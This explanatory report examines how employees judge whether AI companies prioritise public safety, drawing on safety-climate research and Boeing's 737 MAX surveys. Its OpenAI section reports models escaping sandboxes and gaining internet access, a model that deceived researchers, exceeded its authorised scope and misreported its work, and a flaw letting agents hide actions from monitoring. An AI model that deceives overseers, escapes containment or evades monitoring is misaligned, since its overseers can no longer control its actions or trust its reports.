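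A sceptical employee would notice that Anthropic kept its promise to pause while that was easy and dropped it before it could become difficult. On this view, competition is a poor excuse, because a commitment to pause is only worth having if the company will honour it while rivals continue. A more sympathetic colleague could reply that Anthropic could have taken the easier route of defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. Anthropic said it rejected that option because it would undermine the policy's purpose, and it announced the change openly instead. The public might also be no safer if a careful company stopped and less careful ones took the lead.

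Their disagreement is partly about strategy. Suppose both start with a belief of 0.5 that the company puts the public first, and both think a profit-first company would drop the promise with a probability of 0.9. If the sympathetic colleague puts that probability at 0.7 for a public-first company, because pausing alone achieves little, her belief falls only to 0.44. If the sceptic puts it at 0.2, his falls to 0.18. Evidence on whether one company's pause would make the public safer might bring them closer together, but more gossip about the executives' motives would not help much.

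Anthropic's explanation also implies that it should welcome rules that bind its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation covering all US frontier AI companies, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. That fits the sympathetic reading, although a large company can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic supported a specific rule that would delay its own next model, or postponed a profitable release because of a risk report's findings.

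### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began.

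OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests.

An employee who wanted to credit OpenAI could point out that it scrapped a major release during a close race with Anthropic. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. During the September pause, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and disclosed the incident.

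But many of GPT-6.1's faults would have bothered customers too. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to exceed its permissions and then mislead people about its work. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another bad incident could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away.

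So a profit-first company might well have shelved the model too. If an engineer thinks the chance of that is 0.7, and that the chance for a public-first company is 0.9, she should raise her belief that her company is public-first from 0.5 to only 0.56.

She should also avoid counting the two pauses and the cancelled release as three independent pieces of evidence. All three came within a few weeks, after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's models had gone beyond their limits. If fear for the company's reputation explains one of the decisions, it probably explains much of the other two. Treating them as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, would raise her belief to 0.98, which is higher than the evidence supports.

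She would learn more from a case in which customers and the public wanted different things. Suppose users love a model that does exactly what they ask, but some of them could use it to attack other people's computers. If OpenAI held back that model despite expecting to lose a lot of money, the decision would be much harder to explain by concern for sales. Internal forecasts from September would also help by showing how much money managers thought they were giving up by shelving GPT-6.1.

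The quality of the repairs is another clue, especially where customers can't see them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers said in October that they had not verified the fixes. If a later inspection found thorough repairs, that would count in OpenAI's favour, because a company that paused mainly for show would have less reason to fix what outsiders rarely check.

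### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic faced a more direct choice between money and its own rules in September 2025, when the US Defense Department insisted on permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The department had been using Claude since March under a special usage policy. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's court petition, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

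In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate, not a sum set by a court.

The department had issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each one separately. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions",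 but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not announced a decision, and the second designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

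An employee who wants to know what drives Anthropic has to consider its motives, which the judges could set aside. In the company's favour, it turned down a powerful customer and kept its two restrictions after the government punished it. A supplier that cared only about revenue would have had a strong reason to give in. If Anthropic's estimate is right, the loss is large even for a company with its revenue.

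A more skeptical colleague could answer that a principled image helps Anthropic recruit, as its founders have told investors, and that a public stand against surveillance may also attract customers. Giving in later would have damaged that image. Anthropic's leaders may not have expected such a severe response when they refused the department's demand in February, so they may not have knowingly given up billions of dollars. Anthropic's earlier concessions also show that it was willing to relax its other restrictions.

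Estimates that Anthropic made before its refusal would help employees judge its motives, because they would show what its leaders thought they were risking. Employees could also look for refusals that never became public. If the company quietly turned down a profitable customer over surveillance, it gained no publicity, so a desire to look principled would be a less likely explanation. Sales and policy staff would be more likely than most employees to know about such cases.

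People who agree that Anthropic acted on principle may still disagree that it served the public. An employee who thinks elected governments should decide how to use military technology could see the refusal as a private company overriding the public's representatives. A firm stand on weapons is also limited evidence of how the company would act in other conflicts, such as whether it would postpone a profitable launch for another month of tests.

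### Why colleagues see the same event differently

People in different jobs see different parts of a company. A member of the superalignment team would have noticed every rejected request for chips, while an engineer working on ChatGPT might have remembered her own rejected requests and concluded that every team was short of chips. A salesperson who had promised GPT-6.1 to customers would know what the company lost by cancelling it, but might not have seen the test results. Each could reason sensibly from experience and reach a different view of the company.

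Extra information can make the same decision look more or less generous. Suppose two engineers hear that their company has postponed a launch, and each starts with a belief of 0.5 that the company puts the public first. The first engineer knows only that the delay will be expensive. As in the first example, she thinks a public-first company would have postponed with probability 0.6 and a profit-first one with probability 0.15, so her belief rises to 0.8. The second has also seen tests suggesting that customers would have returned the product. He puts the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.85, so his belief rises only to 0.51. If he had instead seen a memo from the finance department urging managers to launch anyway, his belief might have risen above 0.8.

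The information that would show why a company made a decision is often confidential. In October 2026, three former OpenAI employees said the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Colleagues who haven't seen the evidence have to choose between these accounts largely based on whom they trust.

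Trust affects the calculation partly through the prior, because an employee who trusts the company's leaders starts with a higher belief that they put the public first. Suppose one employee starts at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and both put the probability of the costly delay at 0.6 if leaders put the public first and 0.15 if they don't. After the delay, the first employee's belief rises to 0.94 and the second's to 0.5, so the gap between them narrows from 0.60 to 0.44.

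Trust can also change how people interpret the event. If the distrustful employee suspects that his managers stage expensive delays to impress regulators, he may put the probability that a profit-first company would postpone the launch at 0.5 instead of 0.15. His belief then rises only from 0.2 to 0.23, while his trusting colleague's still rises to 0.94. The gap between them grows to 0.71, even though both took the delay as evidence in the company's favour.

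Employees can lose trust in their company without any single major event. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said that he "gradually lost trust" in its leaders' ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 0.5 probability that her company is public-first rather than profit-first. She then sees ten small disappointments, each 0.8 times as likely at a public-first company as at a profit-first one. One disappointment would lower her probability to 0.44, and all ten would lower it to about 0.10 if they were independent. Her manager might still be unable to name anything that had gone badly wrong.

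For the same reason, one expensive delay may do little to win back an employee who has lost trust. Managers could make the delay more convincing by showing staff the forecasts they had when they decided, including its expected cost, and by telling them who had argued against it.

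## How perceived priorities change the care people take

An engineer's opinion of her managers affects the public only if it changes how she works. If she thinks they put profit first, she may run fewer tests and stop mentioning small faults, or she may work as she did before.

According to Goldenhar, the management scholar Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980 and included in it employees' perceptions of what their workplace rewards. Those expected rewards connect employees' perceptions to their behavior.

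*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) describes how employees work out what their managers prioritize. Employees receive many instructions, some of them contradictory. They can't learn much from a single waived rule or safety talk, so they look for a pattern in how managers settle conflicts between safety and output. If supervisors regularly waive safety procedures when production falls behind, workers conclude that speed matters more, even if official policy puts safety first. They then expect managers to reward speed, and they adjust their work accordingly.

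### Why a careful engineer might skip a test

Suppose a required test takes two days and would make an engineer miss a deadline. If her manager puts the deadline first, running the test will cost her 10 points of whatever she wants from work, such as praise or good assignments. If her manager puts safety first, skipping the test will cost her 10 points, but only if the manager finds out. A missed deadline is obvious to everyone, while the manager would notice a skipped test only a quarter of the time. If p is the probability she gives to her manager putting safety first, then

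expected cost of running the test = 10 × (1 − p)

expected cost of skipping it = 10 × p × 0.25

Running the test is in an engineer's own interest only if she thinks there is more than an 80% chance that her manager would support her. If she thinks the chance is 70%, she still has a selfish reason to skip it.

Most people also dislike the thought of hurting someone. If worrying about a skipped test took another 5 points from the engineer's payoff, she would run the test at any p above 0.4. Managers could also change her choice by checking more often. If they always noticed a skipped test, even an engineer who never worried would run it at any p above 0.5.

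Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, explain why people often fail to work carefully. The drawbacks of careful work, such as a slower pace, are immediate, while the benefit is usually just that no accident happens. People give more weight to immediate results than to distant ones, and they underestimate the chance that a rare accident will happen to them. Even workers who could be injured themselves take shortcuts. Zohar and Luria cite figures that attribute about 40% of work accidents to failure to wear the protective gear provided.

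Safety researchers distinguish between compliance, which means following safety procedures, and participation, which means helping colleagues and improving safety beyond what the job requires. The two tend to go together, although one would expect participation to suffer first when employees think speed has priority, since a manager is unlikely to notice if an employee skips a test that nobody asked for. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, asked factory workers about both and found a correlation of at least 0.80 between their answers.

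Perceived priorities can also affect what people report. An employee who admits a mistake may face criticism the same day, while colleagues who avoid repeating it get most of the benefit.

### The influence of the immediate manager

Zohar and Luria's 2005 study covered 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants, with a response rate of 88%. Workers rated 16 statements about top management's commitment to safety and 16 about their direct supervisor's. Over the next three months, observers visited each group at seven random times and recorded what share of the behaviour they saw was safe. A safety inspector also audited the hazards at each plant.

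Plants with a better safety climate had better audit scores, with a correlation of 0.46. Groups with a better climate were also observed behaving more safely, with a correlation of 0.38. On average, 66% of observed behaviour was safe. Based on the 0.38 correlation, we would expect about 71% in a group whose climate score was one standard deviation above average. This difference is modest, but it doesn't depend on workers' own accounts of how careful they are.

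Top management seemed to affect behaviour through supervisors. On its own, a plant's overall climate explained about 5% of the variation in safe behaviour, after allowing for how dangerous the plant was. When Zohar and Luria added each group's climate, the two together explained 19%, and the plant's climate no longer made a statistically significant difference. They think supervisors matter more because workers get praise or criticism from them every day, while a pay review comes once a year.

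Some supervisors depart from the company's priorities. When a group's climate was far from its plant's, the group's was better in 84% of cases. Zohar and Luria took this as a sign that top management tolerates supervisors who are more careful than the company requires, perhaps as long as the extra care doesn't reduce output much. The figure is a little puzzling, though, because workers on average scored their supervisors lower (3.37 out of 5) than top management (3.69).

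A supervisor's consistency also matters. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* cites earlier research on army units, in which the share of conflicts that leaders settled in favour of safety predicted how highly soldiers rated the safety climate. The more consistent those decisions were, the more closely soldiers agreed with one another. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* found that the strength of the climate depended on how simple supervisors' habits were and how much they varied between situations. A manager who protects testing time before one launch and cuts it before the next may leave a team divided over what she wants.

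Managers may also overestimate how good the safety climate is. *In Search of Differences in the Perception of Safety Climate by Employees* (Znajmiecka, Roszko-Wójtowicz and Stasiła-Sieradzka, 2022) surveyed 203 people at the Polish branch of an international manufacturer. On a scale from 50 to 250, shop-floor workers rated its safety climate 182 on average, managers 188, and specialists, including safety staff, 190. The differences in total scores are small, but the groups also differed on specific topics such as the pace of work and fatigue.

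### Profit climates and safe behaviour

In a study of 237 employees at five manufacturing plants in the American Midwest, researchers predicted that workers would have fewer injuries and take more care in principled climates, where people go by the rules, and in benevolent climates. The results supported this prediction for principled climates and partly supported it for benevolent ones. They did not support the prediction that workers in egoistic climates, such as those focused on company profit, would have more injuries and take less care.

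The study examined ethical climates at the local level, where egoism means pursuing company profit, so its result does not support the idea that workers are less careful when they think profit drives their plant. One possible reason is that the profit scale of the Ethical Climate Questionnaire is unreliable. Another is that factory accidents interrupt production and injure the plant's own workers, so managers focused on profit have reasons to prevent them. The result might be different if the accidents harmed strangers instead.

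Broader reviews of ethical climate leave this question open. *Continuities and Extensions of Ethical Climate Theory* (Martin and Cullen, 2006) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. According to *the relationship between corporate ethical climate and employee attitudes*, Martin and Cullen identified more than 170 studies conducted between 1987 and mid-2005. The outcomes they discuss include job satisfaction, psychological well-being, commitment to the organisation and dysfunctional behaviour. Most of these outcomes concern how employees feel, which does not establish how carefully they work.

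*Ethical Climate at the Frontline* combined 67 studies of employees who deal with customers, with 21,118 respondents, and found that a strong ethical climate leads to more customer-oriented behaviour. These employees meet the people they might harm and may lose a sale if they treat them badly. A programmer whose mistake could hurt someone in another country doesn't meet that person or risk losing a sale to them.

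The evidence on safety climate is stronger. Zohar and Polachek cite four meta-analyses published between 2009 and 2011 as evidence that safety climate predicts safety performance and injuries at least as well as any other known indicator of risk, including unguarded physical hazards. One of the four found that safe behaviour was most strongly related to employees' safety knowledge and motivation, closely followed by safety climate. Accidents and injuries were most strongly related to the work group's safety climate, possibly because careful workers can still be hurt by a colleague's carelessness.

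### Does a better climate cause safer work?

Cooper and Phillips (2004) wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show an actual link between safety climate and safety performance. The later meta-analyses give considerable evidence that the two are related, but they can't show on their own that one causes the other.

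Accidents can change the safety climate. After a colleague loses a finger, workers may decide that management never cared about safety. A survey the following month would then find a poor climate in a plant with many injuries, even if workers' perceptions had not contributed to the injuries. An accident could also improve the climate if managers respond with new guards and weekly inspections. A third factor, such as old machinery, could cause both the accidents and the workers' low opinion of management.

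Zohar and Luria measured climate before they observed behaviour, which slightly supports the view that climate affects behaviour. But a group that was careless when observed was probably already careless when its climate was measured, so the order of measurement doesn't show whether the climate or the carelessness came first.

Accident records can also mislead researchers, because many accidents are never recorded. A 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses may go unreported. Workers didn't report them for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. Both fears are likely to be stronger where managers care mainly about output.

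Suppose one plant has a good safety climate and 20 accidents a year, of which workers report 80%. A second plant has a poor climate and 40 accidents, but workers report only a third of them. The first plant would record 16 accidents and the second 13, so the more dangerous plant would look safer. A researcher who relied on those records could conclude that safety climate made no difference, or even that a good one was harmful. Bonuses for low accident numbers can make the problem worse by rewarding workers for not reporting accidents.

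Experiments can deal with some of these problems. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes an experiment in which supervisors received weekly feedback on how often their conversations with workers touched on safety. The feedback came from interviews with the workers. The supervisors' managers also saw it and used it to tell the supervisors that safety had high priority.

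Zohar and Luria's 2003 paper describes a study in which supervisors got feedback and the share of conversations that dealt with safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. In the 18 groups whose supervisors got feedback, minor injuries fell significantly and safety climate improved, while 18 comparison groups showed no change. Workers might have become less willing to report minor injuries to supervisors who had started to take safety seriously, but earplug use also changed, which is harder to explain by under-reporting.

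Zohar and Luria then tried a similar approach at three companies. One was an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors. In its refining section, safety came up in about 35% of supervisors' conversations before the three-month project and 50% by the end. The share kept rising after the feedback stopped, reaching about 70%. The researchers also gave senior managers figures showing that productivity had not suffered. This may have helped the change last, since supervisors had less reason to fear that their bosses would punish them for slower work.

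### A randomised test at a metal plant

Zohar and Polachek ran a randomised experiment with 364 manufacturing workers in 26 teams at a company that builds large metal structures. The supervisors of 13 randomly chosen teams had two feedback sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. The supervisors of the other 13 teams had none until the study was over.

Before each session, researchers phoned seven to nine workers in every team and asked about their last conversation with their supervisor. Workers rated how important he had seemed to consider safety, speed and teamwork. The supervisor then saw their average ratings on a bar chart and set goals for the next round. The people running the sessions gave him no advice on how to meet those goals.

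| Average score | With feedback: first | With feedback: later | Without feedback: first | Without feedback: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in conversation (1–3) | 1.84 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in conversation (1–3) | 2.27 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Workers' own reports of safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
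| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

The audit scores are the best evidence here. Two outside consultants inspected every team's work area before and after the project without knowing which supervisors had received feedback. Scores rose by 1.78 points for teams whose supervisors received feedback and fell by 0.14 for the others. The difference between those changes is more than one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect for two short meetings.

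The climate result is weaker evidence of changed priorities than it seems, because the questionnaire includes the statement that the supervisor frequently talks about safety. Supervisors who had just learned to talk about it more would score higher even if their priorities had stayed the same. Workers in both sets of teams reported behaving more safely, possibly because the phone calls made everyone think about safety.

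The experiment took place at a single plant, and one supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers replaced his team with another. The paper also reports average teamwork ratings of about 0.8 on a scale that starts at 1, which suggests a scoring or reporting error. These problems don't account for the audit results, but other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the size of the effect.

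*Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) reports that only a handful of studies had tested ways to improve safety climate and its outcomes, mostly by working through supervisors. So there is decent evidence that changing what supervisors communicate can make work safer, but less about what happens when a chief executive announces new priorities or the company changes its bonuses.

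### What carries over to AI development

Factory workers who ignore a safety rule often endanger themselves, while the people an AI developer might harm are mostly outside the company. In the earlier example, worry about causing harm lowered the probability at which the engineer would run the test from 0.8 to 0.4. A developer's worry is mostly for strangers, and if it is weak or the danger seems remote, her decision will depend more on what she thinks her manager wants. So perceived priorities could matter more in AI development than in a factory. But many people join AI companies because they worry about the technology, and they may test carefully whatever their managers reward.

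Serious accidents are rare, so teams get little feedback on whether they are being careful enough. Suppose careful testing keeps the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 per release, and carelessness raises it to 1 in 100. Over 20 releases, a careful team has a 98% chance of seeing no accident, and a careless team still has an 82% chance. Most careless teams would therefore see no accidents and could easily conclude that their shortcuts were safe.

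*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how some organisations that run aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids deal with rare failures. They study near misses closely and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. Any member can raise an alarm and halt operations. AI companies also have near misses to study, including the sandbox escapes at OpenAI in 2026. A perceived preference for speed could badly weaken that study, because a team in a hurry may fix the immediate fault without asking what else it reveals.

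AI safety work is partly research, so there may be no agreed procedure to follow, and a lack of care can be harder to observe than a factory worker's missing safety glasses. A researcher who tests a model for deception has to decide how many approaches to try before she reports that she found no sign of it. If she thinks her managers want a clean result by Friday, she can stop early without breaking a rule, and her report may look just like a thorough one.

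This also gives team leaders more discretion. In the plants Zohar and Luria studied, safety climate tended to differ less between groups where work was more routine and followed more detailed procedures. Research at an AI company is far less routine, so safety climate probably varies more between teams there, although the factory data can't show that directly.

### Accountability and autonomy among AI developers

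In a small survey for *How AI Developers' Perceived Accountability Shapes Their AI Design Decisions*, Bartsch and Schmidt (2023) gave 132 people a scenario and asked them about design decisions. Those who felt accountable tended to choose systems that were less autonomous and easier to understand. How much freedom people felt they had in their jobs partly explained this pattern.

The accountable developers also preferred systems that could learn more after deployment. Whether that is the careful choice depends on the product. A system that keeps learning can correct its mistakes but can also change in ways nobody tested before release.

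The other survey covered 97 computer scientists in the United States. OwnYourAI's *Understanding AI Developers' Decision Making in Design*, a vendor's summary of the research, reports that job autonomy explained 21% of the variation in how socially responsible respondents felt for AI (a correlation of about 0.46). But those with more autonomy were also more likely to favour accuracy over fairness when deciding whether a system that recommends science and engineering courses should use gender to make its predictions more accurate.

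Some developers may have thought that more accurate recommendations would serve students better, so this doesn't necessarily mean that freedom makes developers irresponsible. But it does show that developers can feel responsible to society without making the choice that an ethics researcher expects. Neither survey observed people at work, and people who already feel responsible may seek out jobs with more freedom, so the results can't show what would happen if a company gave its developers more autonomy.

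Written principles seem to have little effect by themselves. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, cites research that found ethical principles had no significant influence on technology developers' decisions. He points out that breaking an AI ethics code usually has few or no consequences. That fits Zohar's account, in which employees go by what managers reward. Hagendorff would put more weight on developers' character, such as their honesty and sense of responsibility, though he thinks organisational structures matter too.

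### What culture cannot do by itself

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. They argue that culture influences which safety actions people consider possible and legitimate, but doesn't ensure that anyone takes them. In a good culture, a junior pilot can overrule a senior one in an emergency, but whether her decision stands depends on the organisation having already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

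For their audits at the metal plant, Zohar and Polachek removed from the checklist any risks that depended on senior management, leaving only hazards that teams could control themselves. A supervisor who talks about safety can get his team to clear a walkway, but he may not have the money to replace a dangerous machine. Similarly, an AI team leader can encourage thorough testing, but senior managers decide whether to release the model.

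Careful work can fail to prevent harm if the organization doesn't act on it. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

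Appointing an official critic may not help much either. In experiments, devil's advocates have had limited effect when colleagues see their criticism as a formality. Kroll and colleagues argue that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions.

They propose site reliability engineering, which technology companies use to keep online services running, as a better model. Its main tool is the error budget, an agreed limit on how much a service may fail. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds the limit, engineers can delay new features until the service is more stable. Leaders can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

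With such a limit, an engineer has less need to guess what her manager would prefer, because the company settled the conflict before anyone knew which launch the limit would delay. An AI company could likewise decide in advance which test results would stop a release. It would also have to keep that promise under pressure, and Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its safety framework in 2026.

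Downtime drives away a company's own customers, so the company also has a commercial reason to respect its error budget. AI safety often lacks that incentive. Where safety runs against a company's short-term and long-term interests, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside the company, for example through regulation.

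## Boeing's employee surveys and the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers already work under the kind of outside regulation that Kroll and colleagues recommend. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of a new model before Boeing can deliver it to US airlines, but Boeing's own employees do much of the checking for the FAA. In November 2016, at the height of certification work on the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees about pressure at work. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

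The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the survey and the decisions around it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, so its conclusions are one party's, but it quotes heavily from Boeing's emails and documents.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

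Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees, called designees here, approve designs and tests on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,000 designees in 2022. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. Manufacturers' designees routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

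A designee who rejects a test report may be doing what the FAA wants while delaying a project her manager has to finish. She is in a similar position to the engineer deciding whether to run a two-day test, but she also has a formal duty to the FAA.

### The 2016 survey

More than 520 designees took part in the survey, and 39% (about 200 people) believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80%, or about 31% of all respondents, had encountered more than one such situation, so isolated incidents can't explain most of the result. In their comments, designees mentioned heavy workloads, schedule pressure and confusion about their dual role.

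The survey also showed that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure, according to a letter to colleagues from DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee.

Designees described pressure they had felt themselves, whereas the Ethical Climate Questionnaire measures what employees think normally drives decisions at their company. A designee with one pushy manager could report undue pressure and still believe that Boeing put passengers first. The results are therefore better evidence of production pressure than of a company-profit climate.

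Boeing did not include the survey in the records it gave Congress. An individual supplied it, according to Bloomberg. When the committee asked chief executive Dennis Muilenburg about the 39% at a hearing in October 2019, he emphasised that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. But people can know how to report a problem and still be afraid to.

Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, told the same hearing that the company trained managers in how to treat designees and audited the results, and that the FAA had agreed with its actions. These measures seem to have achieved little, since a 2019 survey showed no sign of improvement from three years earlier. Aviation Week reports that 40.1% of designees in the 2019 survey reported interference and 37.1% worried about retaliation. The wording may have changed between the surveys, and the crashes may have made people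 more willing to complain or more afraid to.

### Cost and schedule decisions

The House committee documented several decisions in which cost or schedule were major factors. One concerned synthetic airspeed, which calculates an aircraft's speed from other data so that pilots don't have to rely on a faulty sensor. In February 2013, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making it standard on the MAX would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". Level B training doesn't require a flight simulator, so it saves airlines money and makes the aircraft easier to sell.

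In March 2014, an internal Boeing document recommended adding synthetic airspeed to the MAX and the previous 737 model, but Boeing left the system out. Adding the system was one of eight changes proposed to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft, a type of accident that had killed 1,493 people on board between 2002 and 2011.

A Boeing engineer later filed an internal complaint, which newspapers reported in October 2019. The engineer said employees had raised the idea with managers three times, and managers had rejected it because of cost and the possible effect on pilot training. The engineer feared retaliation and described a "suppressive cultural attitude" towards criticism of company policy. Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, told the committee he hadn't known of any effort to install the system. He said Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule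 or cost, or because the aircraft didn't need them.

The written warning about training is stronger evidence than either man's later account because its author wrote it before there was a crash to explain. It shows that a commercial goal counted against a safety feature. Some engineers thought the feature might have made the MAX much safer, but the warning doesn't show that it would have prevented either crash.

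The committee also heard from Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In June 2018, as Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52, he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. Pierson wrote that workers were exhausted and were bypassing established processes because of schedule pressure. He recommended a temporary halt to production.

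Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule. He and Pierson met more than five weeks later. Pierson said he told Campbell that the military would stop an operation under such conditions, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept raising output, and Pierson retired early in August. He later wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and the board, but Boeing did not cut production until after the second crash.

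Pierson had no part in designing the MAX, though, and the committee found no evidence that the factory problems he identified contributed to either crash.

The pressure to rush and meet short-term targets harmed passengers, and in the long run it also harmed shareholders. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and by December 2019 Boeing had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage. A company that cared only about money, but judged the risk correctly, would have paid a great deal to avoid that.

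### Did pressure cause the design flaw?

The flaw was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, and in both crashes false readings from that sensor activated it repeatedly.

Boeing's design documents for MCAS, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) published with a hearing record, suggest that engineers misjudged the danger. In a revision dated March 2016, they extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.65 degrees at high speed. After simulator tests, they rated the hazard of an unwanted activation at low speed as minor. They also noted that pilots typically took about four seconds to react to a runaway tail, and that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could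 be catastrophic.

In June 2016, Boeing engineers asked what a false sensor reading would do to MCAS and whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. According to the House committee, their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or failed to address them adequately. The survey followed in November, so it came after the main design choices. Boeing then had only about four months to act on the results before the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

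Pressure could have affected MCAS before anyone measured that pressure. To show that it did, investigators would need evidence that people who worked on MCAS approved something or kept quiet because of pressure from their managers. The survey can't provide this evidence because, as Bloomberg points out, it covered employees on a range of airliners. Results for each aircraft would help, because if designees on other models reported just as much pressure, pressure alone could not explain why the MAX had this flaw.

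The 2016 survey is famous because two crashes followed. Other manufacturers may have had equally bad results without a disaster, and nobody would have asked to see them. One case therefore can't show how often such results are followed by an accident.

Looking for a single cause may be a mistake. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) presents the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that accidents involve a whole system of people, technology and institutions, and that explaining them as a chain of events misses much of that system. At Boeing, pressure may have slightly weakened several checks without determining the outcome of any. The survey gave Boeing a good reason to re-examine recent approvals and find out which ones its designees had felt pushed into, but it did not show that the approval of MCAS was one of them.

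### Reform and later surveys

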